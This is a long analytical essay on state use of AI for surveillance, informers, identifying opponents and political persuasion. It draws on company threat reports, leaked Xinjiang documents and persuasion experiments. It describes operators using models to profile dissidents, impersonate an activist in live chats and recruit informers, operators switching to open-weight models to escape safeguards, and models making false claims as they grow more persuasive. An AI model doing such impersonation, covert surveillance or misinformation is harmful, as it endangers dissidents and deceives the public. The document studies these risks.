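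Anthropic found one operator in China running what was probably an intelligence desk for religious affairs. The operator used Claude to turn sources in several languages into dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church. Each dossier had a section for material that officials could use as leverage over the person. Anthropic says that a unit with many teams of analysts shrank to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. But it gives no staff numbers, and in its fuller account of the case it says only that one operator did a team's work.

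Another Chinese operation, probably a contractor's, fed Claude 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day and had it write briefings for officials. The operator told Claude to score each item for political sensitivity and to put scare quotes around terms such as "human rights violations." In a separate case, a local state security bureau's daily reports described Uyghur advocacy as adjacent to terrorism. A model may interpret an article correctly and still write whatever its user wants to read. Officials who rely on such briefings could be as misinformed as East Germany's leaders were by the Stasi.

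The amounts of text in these cases are small. One Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At the price used above and about 50 tokens per tweet, a small model could read all of them once for less than a dollar. The unit could evidently have afforded to read far more, so it was probably limited by how many posts it could collect or how many results it could act on. The organisation it belonged to claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, which is a lot for human analysts but a tiny fraction of the country's population.

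OpenAI's reports are stronger evidence of demand for AI surveillance tools than of their use. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan six foreign platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. A second user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, wanted a proposal for software to compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the police class as high-risk. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that any government body had used either tool. *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) mentions another group of accounts, also probably from China, whose users wanted help designing monitoring systems.

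Some operations that use AI still need staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports covered a campaign against government critics at home and abroad. The campaign ran Chinese models on its own machines but still had at least hundreds of human operators. Their work went well beyond reading and included harassing dissidents and running thousands of fake accounts. The figures come from the user's own reports and may be exaggerated.

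In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Most of the company's cases support his claim, since they involve dissidents and minorities whom the same governments have pursued for years. Mali is a partial exception, because its system collects data from everyone with a SIM card.

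Companies can report only the misuse they catch on their own models. Anthropic says it published its most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to how common the practice is. Klein has seen operators switch to open-weight models, whose parameters are published for anyone to run, when Anthropic's safeguards got in their way, and a careful intelligence service would start with one. A government running such a model can read people's messages without any company seeing the requests. State use is therefore probably more extensive than these reports show, but none of them describes a government using a model to read everything its population says.

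### What encryption blocks

End-to-end encryption prevents a state from using a language model to read messages it intercepts in bulk, so the state has to get them from a device or a person at one end of each conversation.

It can still collect metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and often from where. With enough metadata, software can pick out the person who rings everyone the night before a protest. Lakana 360 also flags people who use encryption or a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the sites a person visits. The flag gives the police a list of people to investigate where few people use such tools, but it helps them very little where nearly everyone has an encrypted messaging app.

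Attackers can sometimes read encrypted messages without breaking into the phone. Anthropic describes a group, apparently Russian state spies, that took over WhatsApp accounts by linking its own browsers to them, as a user might link a laptop. WhatsApp treated these browsers as the victims' own devices, so the group didn't have to break the encryption. The group suppressed read receipts so that the victims wouldn't notice, and exported their conversations in bulk.

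The same group had AI agents monitor whether security software detected its malware, and rewrite the malware until it went undetected. Skilled people used to do this work, so AI is already reducing the labour in each attack. Amodei expects that sufficiently powerful AI could break into any computer system in the world. The Russian operation was much more limited. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among its targets, chosen mostly for their connection to Ukraine. Attacking a whole population's phones would give defenders many more chances to discover the method and block it.

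Encryption does not stop a member of a conversation from passing it on, and large groups are especially exposed. If one person in 90 is an informer, as in East Germany, the chance that a randomly chosen group of n people includes at least one is 1 − (89/90)ⁿ. That is about 5 per cent for a group of five, 43 per cent for a group of 50 and 89 per cent for a group of 200. Police choose which groups to infiltrate, so a group that organises protests would be more likely to include an informer than a random group of the same size.

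### AI informers

An AI informer would be an artificial persona that joins a private group and reports what the members say. It would not need the recruiting and secret meetings that took up Stasi officers' time. A language model could run thousands of personas at once, read every message as it arrived and ask a friendly question when the conversation became vague.

Ball describes a hypothetical near-future United States in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas in different cities, supposedly to watch for foreign interference. The personas post for months to build up a history, then join the Signal and Telegram groups that residents use to organise against immigration raids. The government then knows the meeting place and who is coming before anyone reaches the street. Ball argues that all the necessary technology already exists.

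No published case shows a state running AI informers in this way. S2T, the surveillance vendor, had created more than 255 synthetic accounts. A company brochure that journalists uncovered in 2023 advertised fake accounts for infiltrating private WhatsApp and Telegram groups. Anthropic found no evidence that the firm had used these later stages against real people before the ban.

In the Chinese case that comes closest, an operator used AI to recruit human informers in an operation targeting Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army. The operator, who spoke no Arabic, collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and used Claude to find people under financial stress or separated from their families. Claude drafted messages to them in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in, while the operator offered money for reports on the fighters' units. Claude refused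 to create fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

The best evidence that an AI persona can pass as a trusted contact comes from an Iranian opposition network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization. It copied a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that AI was involved. The network built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from some 52,000 archived messages. However, the contacts already trusted the real activist. An invented person would have to earn that trust, and nobody has published a test of how often a cautious group would admit one.

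Groups can ask a newcomer to make a video call or name a member who will vouch for them. Better models will probably be able to fake the video call, and an AI that had taken over a member's account could supply the recommendation. Because an AI couldn't turn up in person, a group that admits only people its members have met can keep software out. A human informer could still get in, and the group will struggle to grow fast enough to organise a large protest.

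## Singling out opponents from a whole population

A government that can read much of what its people write still has to decide whom to act against. Sometimes it already has a suspect. When Moscow police run a photograph from a protest through the Sfera system, they know what the person in it did and only need a name. It is much harder to find the people in a whole population's records who might organise the next protest when the police have no reason to suspect them.

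Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI can confirm who a suspect is but is far less reliable at picking unknown opponents out of millions of ordinary people. They also argue that better AI won't fix this, which, if they are right, puts a lasting limit on mass control.

### The calibration dilemma

Software that looks for unknown opponents typically gives each person a risk score, and someone has to decide how high a score justifies action. With a lower threshold, the police miss fewer opponents (false negatives) but flag more innocent people (false positives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

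Opponents are rare, so a system that wrongly flags even a small share of everyone else will flag more non-opponents than opponents. Once the police treat a keyword or a route as suspicious, people who want to stay unnoticed avoid it, while a model trained on last year's protesters keeps flagging last year's habits. The data also pass through local officials and software vendors who may gain by distorting them. An official may exaggerate threats when his superiors want vigilance and hide them when his superiors want calm.

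Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that human checks don't remove the dilemma either. If the software acts alone, even a small error rate across a whole country leads to thousands of wrongful punishments. Requiring a person to verify each alert creates a backlog, and the ruler loses much of the speed that made AI attractive.

### The arithmetic of rare opponents

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged person really is an opponent:

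P(opponent | flag) = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here b is the base rate (the share of the population who are opponents), r is the recall (the share of opponents the test flags), and f is the share of innocent people it flags.

Suppose a city of one million people has 100 opponents, and a test correctly classifies 99 per cent of opponents and 99 per cent of everyone else. It flags 99 opponents, but also 9,999 of the other 999,900 people, so only about 1 per cent of its 10,098 flags are correct. Anastasopoulos and Lian use a rarer target, ten threats in a million people, for which about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

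The police could raise the threshold, but how much that would help depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose the scores of opponents and of innocent people follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to produce the 99 per cent figures. The ruler's options would then include these:

| Innocent people flagged | Opponents caught, out of 100 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
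| 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 94 | 9% |
| 100 | 82 | 45% |
| 10 | 65 | 87% |

More opponents go free with each row down the table, as the calibration dilemma implies. But a ruler content to catch two-thirds of them would have to target very few other people. The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that scores follow bell curves, which matters most at the extremes. A real city contains innocent people whose records look like an opponent's, such as a historian who reads banned pamphlets for work. Some of them would be flagged wherever the police set the threshold.

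### Testing more than once

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This is true of a single test with fixed error rates, but a ruler can test people more than once.

Suppose the police give everyone flagged by the first test a second, equally accurate test. Suppose also that the two tests' errors are independent, so an innocent person who failed the first is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the second. About 98 opponents and 100 innocent people would remain flagged. A third independent test would leave about 97 opponents and one innocent person.

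Repeated tests single out opponents quickly because each flag multiplies the odds that a given resident is an opponent by 0.99/0.01, or 99. The odds are 1 to 9,999 before any test, about 1 to 101 after one flag, roughly even after two, and 97 to 1 after three.

The later tests can also be much more thorough, because they cover only the people the first test flagged. Lermen and colleagues reported a cost of one to four dollars per profile, so investigating all 10,098 people with a language model would cost about $10,000 to $40,000.

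The rarity of opponents is therefore not a permanent obstacle by itself. A ruler who could catch 97 of 100 opponents and wrongly arrest one person would have little need for the perfect police state that Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude is mathematically impossible. They are right that errors would never fall to zero. Whether a ruler could get errors as low as in this example depends on whether they really are independent.

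### Why tests share their errors

Three models that read the same messages are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Suppose one in 20 of the innocent people flagged by the first test, or 500 people, resemble the historian, so that every later test flags them too. After three tests, the police would have a list of 97 opponents and about 501 innocent people, so only 16 per cent of the people on it would be opponents. Ten more tests of the same kind would not remove those 500 people from the list.

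Different tests can also miss the same opponents. In a frightened population, many people hide their real opinions in public because stating them is dangerous, a behaviour known as preference falsification. A loyal citizen and a careful opponent may write much the same things. If an opponent's messages contain no trace of her views, every model that reads them will miss her, so a recall of 99 per cent is a very generous assumption.

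Repression may make this worse over time. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", which argues that the more a government represses people, the less useful its data becomes for training AI, because people who fear repression change their behaviour.

To get more independent errors, a ruler needs a different kind of evidence, such as bank records, a house search or a report from someone who knows the suspect. He also needs investigators who will accept evidence that a suspect is innocent.

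### Suspicious journeys on American roads

Police in the United States have long used number-plate readers to find stolen cars and follow leads. They now also use the readers to pick out drivers whom nobody had suspected. In the ACLU report *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns "Suspicious"*, Stanley (2026) describes this as a move from investigating suspicion to generating it.

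Flock, which makes license plate readers, advertised in 2025 that its software could alert police to suspicious travel patterns and show which cars often appear together. Security researchers have counted more than 335,000 Flock cameras across the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns 'suspicious'*.

The US Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers. An algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route, according to an Associated Press investigation in PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (2025). Local police then stop the car for a minor traffic offence and often hide the real reason, even from the courts, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025).

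In September 2025 an officer stopped Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties on a road trip, as she drove from New Orleans towards Florida. By her account, he first said that she had stayed in the left lane too long. He then asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans, because his system showed no sightings of her car there. He relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum, and told her that he worked for the FBI and that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel patterns. Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive* points out that the ACLU hasn't identified the software, so outsiders don't know how it flagged her. The pamphlet was an independent check, because the gap in camera coverage that misled the officer didn't affect it.

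In March 2022, a Bexar County deputy stopped Alek Schott, who sells oilfield equipment, as he drove home after a night in Carrizo Springs, a Texas town near the Mexican border. The deputy had received a tip about Schott's truck through a WhatsApp group, from a man he knew only as "Kiki", according to Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*. The deputy said Schott had drifted out of his lane, but dashcam footage showed that he hadn't.

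The Institute for Justice (2023), the law firm that represented Schott, says that the deputy treated his calm answers as suspicious and that a drug dog's handler prompted it to alert. If so, neither the questions nor the dog independently tested the officers' suspicion, because both results depended on what they already believed. The officers held Schott for 76 minutes and found nothing illegal. He sued for a dollar a minute, and in September 2026 a federal jury awarded him $76.

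"Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," the deputy said after the search. Taken literally, that means one search in ten succeeds. Texas police as a whole found contraband in about one in five of the nearly one million traffic-stop searches they reported in one year, according to Techdirt's *Texas Cops Engage In Millions Of Roadside Searches*. The deputy's remark isn't a measurement, and the state's figures combine several kinds of search, so the comparison can't show that the flagged drivers were worse targets, but it also gives no sign that they were better ones.

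Stanley writes that the algorithms will inevitably catch far more innocent people than wrongdoers. Base rates make that likely, but his evidence is a set of incidents, and he doesn't say how many drivers the software flagged or how many of them had broken the law. Schott's lawyers say that Bexar County's practice lasted four years and affected thousands of drivers. One of them told Texas Public Radio (*Houston area man wins Fourth Amendment case against Bexar sheriff*, 2026) that officers expected to find evidence of some crime if they got into as many cars as possible, an approach that doesn't require accurate predictions.

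Checks like the one on Schott also take a lot of labour. If three officers spent 76 minutes on each of the 10,098 people flagged in the example, the checks would take about 38,000 officer-hours, or a week's work for nearly a thousand officers. A city of a million might manage that once, but not every week.

Another of Stanley's cases shows how two kinds of evidence can mislead for the same reason. At the Border Patrol's direction, a local officer stopped a driver for a small furniture-moving company who had come from South Carolina. Police found nothing illegal in his truck but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. A job moving furniture could explain both the long drive and the cash, even though they look like two separate signs of smuggling. The Border Patrol now also analyses Americans' finances to flag drivers, according to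 a September 2026 Military.com report listed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Financial records may clear some drivers, but they could easily increase suspicion of anyone whose work involves both travel and cash.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

In Xinjiang, Chinese authorities used automated flags to decide whom to intern. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data on residents from many sources and gives officials lists of people to investigate. The campaign officially targeted terrorists, but Human Rights Watch (2018) found that it covered anyone suspected of political disloyalty, which could mean any Uyghur.

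A secret bulletin from June 2017 records what happened to the people it flagged. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, published it in 2019 among the leaked documents known as the China Cables. According to the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June. Local officials then investigated them, with these results:

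| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained as criminals | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The figures for the four prefectures add up to 24,612, so the English text contains at least one error. Even so, the figures show that officials detained two-thirds of the people on the list within the week and could have cleared at most 419. The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that officials judged almost everyone on the list fit for detention or internment.

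If the platform had been like the 99 per cent test above, an honest second check would have cleared nearly everyone. Officials may have cleared so few because they defined disloyalty so broadly that most flags counted as correct. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four prefectures, and found that the platform had apparently flagged the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The grounds included receiving four calls from a sister abroad, studying the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone and being born after the 1980s. Terrorism or extremism was the listed reason for about 10 per cent of detentions, but none of those entries included an accusation of violence.

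The checks were also far from independent, because the same organisations supplied the evidence and checked the result. According to the University of British Columbia, police and officials who visit homes collect information for the platform, which sends names back to police stations and the offices that run the visits. The bulletin also treats failed checks as grounds for suspicion. It describes people who are hard to verify as "risks within risks", although the problems it lists include people who had moved away and dead people whose identity documents others were using.

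Four days later, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) described a second filter. The platform had found 1,869,310 Uyghurs who used Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app. The platform narrowed them down to 40,557, about 2 per cent, who belonged to suspect groups and had "harmful tags". The groups included associates of unauthorised imams and people with relatives who had stayed abroad for a long time. This filter relied on the platform's records, so it could repeat any errors in them. Local officials had three days to report on the people it selected, and anyone they couldn't clear was to be sent to "concentrated training".

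An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that local arrest quotas led officials to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and accuse them of extremism. Later, the official said, officials worn out by the number of checks asked leading questions and recorded that everything was fine. If engineers trained a model on those arrest records, it could learn to label drunkards as extremists, and it would score well when they tested it against the same records.

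Police phone searches in Urumqi, the region's capital, give a rare indication of the base rate. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times for any of 50,000 files they considered violent or terrorist. Radio Free Asia's *Rights group says Xinjiang phone search program targets Uyghurs* reports that they found matches on about 1,400 phones, which is roughly one in 860. China Digital Times' *Xinjiang Police Use Quran Verses To Flag Uyghurs For Interrogation* reports that 57 per cent of the matching files appeared to be common religious material. The police searched each phone about nine times on average, but repeating a search with the same list gives the same result unless the files on the phone have changed.

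### A ruler who accepts mistakes

False positives may not matter much to an unprincipled ruler. Official documents quoted by Human Rights Watch (2019) instructed officials in Xinjiang that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". A ruler who thinks this way can set a low threshold for flagging people, catch nearly all the opponents his system can recognise, and imprison thousands of innocent people with them.

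Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that people learn from false positives that "compliance is no guarantee of safety." People obey partly because they expect to be left alone if they do. If the police punish obedient and disobedient people at similar rates, obeying no longer protects them, and those who expect to be punished anyway have less reason to avoid opposition.

How far this reply holds depends on the difference between an opponent's risk of being flagged and an innocent person's. In the example of 100 opponents, 99 per cent of the flagged people are innocent, but the system flags only 1 per cent of innocent people, compared with 99 per cent of opponents. People are therefore still safer if they obey, even though nearly all the prisoners are innocent. A ruler who screened his population once could tolerate far more error than the low share of correct flags suggests.

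If the police ran the test every week, its errors were independent from week to week, and a single flag led to arrest, an innocent person's chance of being arrested within a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41 per cent. Independent errors help a ruler who waits for several flags before acting, but they spread fear and resentment if he acts on a single one. If the test wrongly flagged the same people every week, most of the population would stay safe and might learn to avoid resembling those it flagged.

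Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that up to one million of Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, or as many as one in 13, were held in camps. Many of them could not have avoided detention by obeying, because their year of birth counted against them. The authorities still kept control, but they were using the resources of a huge state against a minority. A ruler who did the same to the group that supplies his soldiers and police would take a greater risk.

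Anastasopoulos and Lian cite China's health codes as evidence of a backlash. During the pandemic, an app gave people a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. It wrongly gave some people red codes, often without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In Henan province in 2022, customers of several rural banks tried to withdraw their money after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. The protests continued, and in July the *Guardian* reported that a demonstration over the frozen accounts had ended in violence.

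The Henan officials already knew which people had lost access to their savings, so they didn't need to predict anything. Their use of the codes shows how easily a government can act against a known group once software controls movement, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI can find unknown opponents.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also link anger at arbitrary controls to the nationwide "White Paper" protests of November 2022. The government lifted many restrictions on 7 December but detained some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between strict and loose control "threshold whiplash". The protests show that public anger can force a government to back down, but lockdowns had confined whole neighbourhoods for months, so many people shared the same grievance. Far fewer would share one if a system wrongly flagged one person in a hundred.

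### What better models could change

Some false positives occur because a system has enough evidence but reasons poorly about it. A crude system flags the historian because he reads banned pamphlets. A more capable model could look up his job and clear him, so better AI should reduce the number of innocent people whom every test flags. It could also keep up with new slang and examine each alert in detail, which would ease the backlog that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect.

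AI could also gather new evidence. An AI informer might invite a suspect to a fake protest meeting and record the reply. This could provide evidence that the suspect's old messages didn't contain, although people would grow wary once they heard about such traps.

The ruler would also have trouble finding out how well his system worked. An arrest prevents whatever the suspect might have done, so the ruler can't learn whether the prediction was right. He could measure the error rate by leaving a random sample of flagged people free and watching them for a year. However, local officials would have good reason to arrest these people anyway, because the officials would take the blame if one of them organised a riot.

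Some future opponents can't be found because they haven't yet decided to oppose anyone. A woman may join a protest next month because her factory closes or her friends ask her to come. An excellent model might correctly estimate that 200,000 people like her each have a 5 per cent chance of joining. The ruler could then expect about 10,000 of them to protest, but would still have to choose between arresting all 200,000 and waiting to see who came.

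## Changing beliefs through conversation

A ruler who can't tell which of his subjects will turn against him could try to keep all of them loyal. Language models could talk to each of them individually, which no propaganda ministry has the staff to do. At the small-model price used earlier for reading speech, sending six replies of about 300 words to each of 100 million people would cost less than $100,000. A series of large experiments has tested whether such conversations change what people believe.

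### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, researchers recruit adults online and ask how far they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person either to talk with a model that argues for the statement or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone answers again. If the first group now averages 60 and the control group averages 50, the effect is ten points. Without a control group, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the model's arguments from changes that would have happened anyway.

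A ten-point effect may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, not necessarily that one person in ten changed sides. Some participants may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A follow-up survey weeks or months later helps with that problem and shows how much of the change has lasted.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 participants in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved participants' views by an average of 9.4 points across all the versions tested. The paper estimates that a system combining everything that increased persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A conversation was 41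 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

Training for persuasion made some models much more persuasive. Researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to persuade most. Commercial models, which their developers had already trained heavily, gained only about 0.6 points. But the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. An unprincipled actor could therefore build a competent persuader on its own computers, without the consent of a leading AI company.

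Model size mattered less than final training. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same size but different final training were 3.5 points apart, more than the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

Personalisation added less than half a point on average and never more than one point. In the simplest version, the model received a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. Other versions also used facts such as age, gender and party. The small effect is surprising for anyone who expects AI propaganda to exploit each person's weaknesses, but an assistant could learn far more about someone in a year than these political profiles contained.

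The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and so did "deep canvassing", a method that relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience.

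The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent of their claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker ones. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the team told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A ruler with a weak case would still lose little by letting a model invent evidence, unless his subjects could tell it was invented.

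### Contests with expert persuaders

A nine-point effect is hard to judge without knowing how large an effect a skilled person could have in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data. They covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them chose the ten policy issues that everyone argued, and they were paid for about eight hours of research.

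| Persuader | Average effect on opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the 56 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 50 per cent more claims, but the improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the human persuaders did better than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

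The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The most likely explanation is that AI wins by supplying more material than a person can type, and these results show no sign of a hidden psychological technique. This also suggests a limit to how persuasive AI can be, since a person can read only so much in 14 minutes, however intelligent the writer is.

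People whose conversations contained a larger share of false claims were about as likely as others to feel that their partner had made things up. False claims also persuaded people about as well as true ones. People without independent sources would therefore have little protection from a model that their rulers had trained to misinform them.

In the last experiment, each participant talked to either an AI or a canvasser and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, more than three times the canvassers' effect of about 7 pence. The money was real, but the amounts were small and few people oppose the cause.

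### How quickly the effect fades

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people a month after their nine-minute conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

In the 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again five to ten months after the contests. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

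A lasting two-point shift in opinion on a policy could matter in a close election if it carried over to votes. It would do very little for a dictator who wants people to accept the arrest of their neighbours. He would need to have many conversations with them, and nobody knows how the effects add up.

If each conversation moves someone by ten points, and 40 per cent of the effect survives for a month, then with one conversation a month the total just after each one would approach 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With one a week and the same rate of fading, it would approach about 52 points, enough to turn many opponents into supporters. The weekly figure is probably much too high, because it assumes that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first, even though the best arguments would no longer be new. But the follow-up suggests that what survives the first month fades more slowly,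 which would make the total higher. Finding the real total would require an experiment that repeated the conversations for months and then measured how much of the effect lasted.

### Elections and reluctant listeners

People who have already chosen a presidential candidate might be harder to move than people who have seldom thought about a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested how far chatbots could move voters before elections in three countries. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 election, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effect on Trump voters was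 about four times that of conventional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, who took part before their countries' 2025 elections, the shifts were around ten points.

The American results are consistent with strong loyalties limiting persuasion, but the larger shifts in Canada and Poland show that people can still be persuaded during a national election. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it isn't clear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign.

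Other studies have found no special advantage for conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues and found almost no difference in how persuasive they were. Argyle et al. (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes, but that tailoring the messages or letting people reply added little to the effect of a single generic message. These results conflict with the 2025 British experiments, which found a large advantage for conversation. The difference may come from how the researchers instructed the models, since the British team got its best results by telling them to include many facts. If a short video can persuade people as well as a chatbot can, a ruler who already controls television would gain less from chatbots.

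All of these experiments relied on people who had agreed to take part. Most people outside a study can end the conversation when they like, and many participants don't return even within one. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) invited Italian adults to discuss climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with a model once a week for four weeks. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations. Some of the others may have had technical problems or never begun, but the low completion rate suggests that it would be hard to hold a whole population's attention with arguments about public affairs. A 14-minute conversation with each of 100 million people would also take more than 23 million hours of their time.

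People may also resent being contacted in this way. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or a chatbot contacted them to change their mind on an issue they cared about. It reports a penalty both for trying to persuade and for using AI. However, participants were judging an imagined contact, and people who dislike being contacted may still be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive.

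A government could make the conversations compulsory, for instance as part of school lessons or applications for benefits, but people would then have reason to distrust it and to say whatever ended the session soonest. No experiment has tested persuasion under those conditions. It would be easier to put the persuasion inside an assistant that people already use for other purposes. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade them, and that the direction of the shift depended on the model's stance. A user who asks an assistant to explain a news story could hear one side of it without having agreed to a political debate.

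Competing messages would weaken the effect in a free country. In the experiments, one persuader has the listener's whole attention and nobody argues the other side. In an election, each party could use the same models, and their efforts might partly cancel out. A ruler who silences other sources wouldn't face this competition, so persuasion and censorship would be far stronger together than either alone.

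Training listeners may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one being trained. Their odds of being persuaded by an AI afterwards were 42 per cent lower than those of a control group. If half the control group had been persuaded, that would mean about 37 per cent of the trained group. The result was only just statistically significant by the usual test, and it covers only today's models. It is still some evidence against Amodei's view that defending against AI propaganda will require comparably powerful AI. An unprincipled government would be unlikely to offer such training, though its opponents might.

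### From opinion to action

People who agree with a ruler may still not do what he wants. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between opinion and action with 14,779 British adults. After talking with an AI model for an average of seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

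Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, there was almost no correlation between how much the AI changed opinions and how much it increased signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act got more signatures, and a mixture of all the methods got the most, raising the rate by nearly 24 points.

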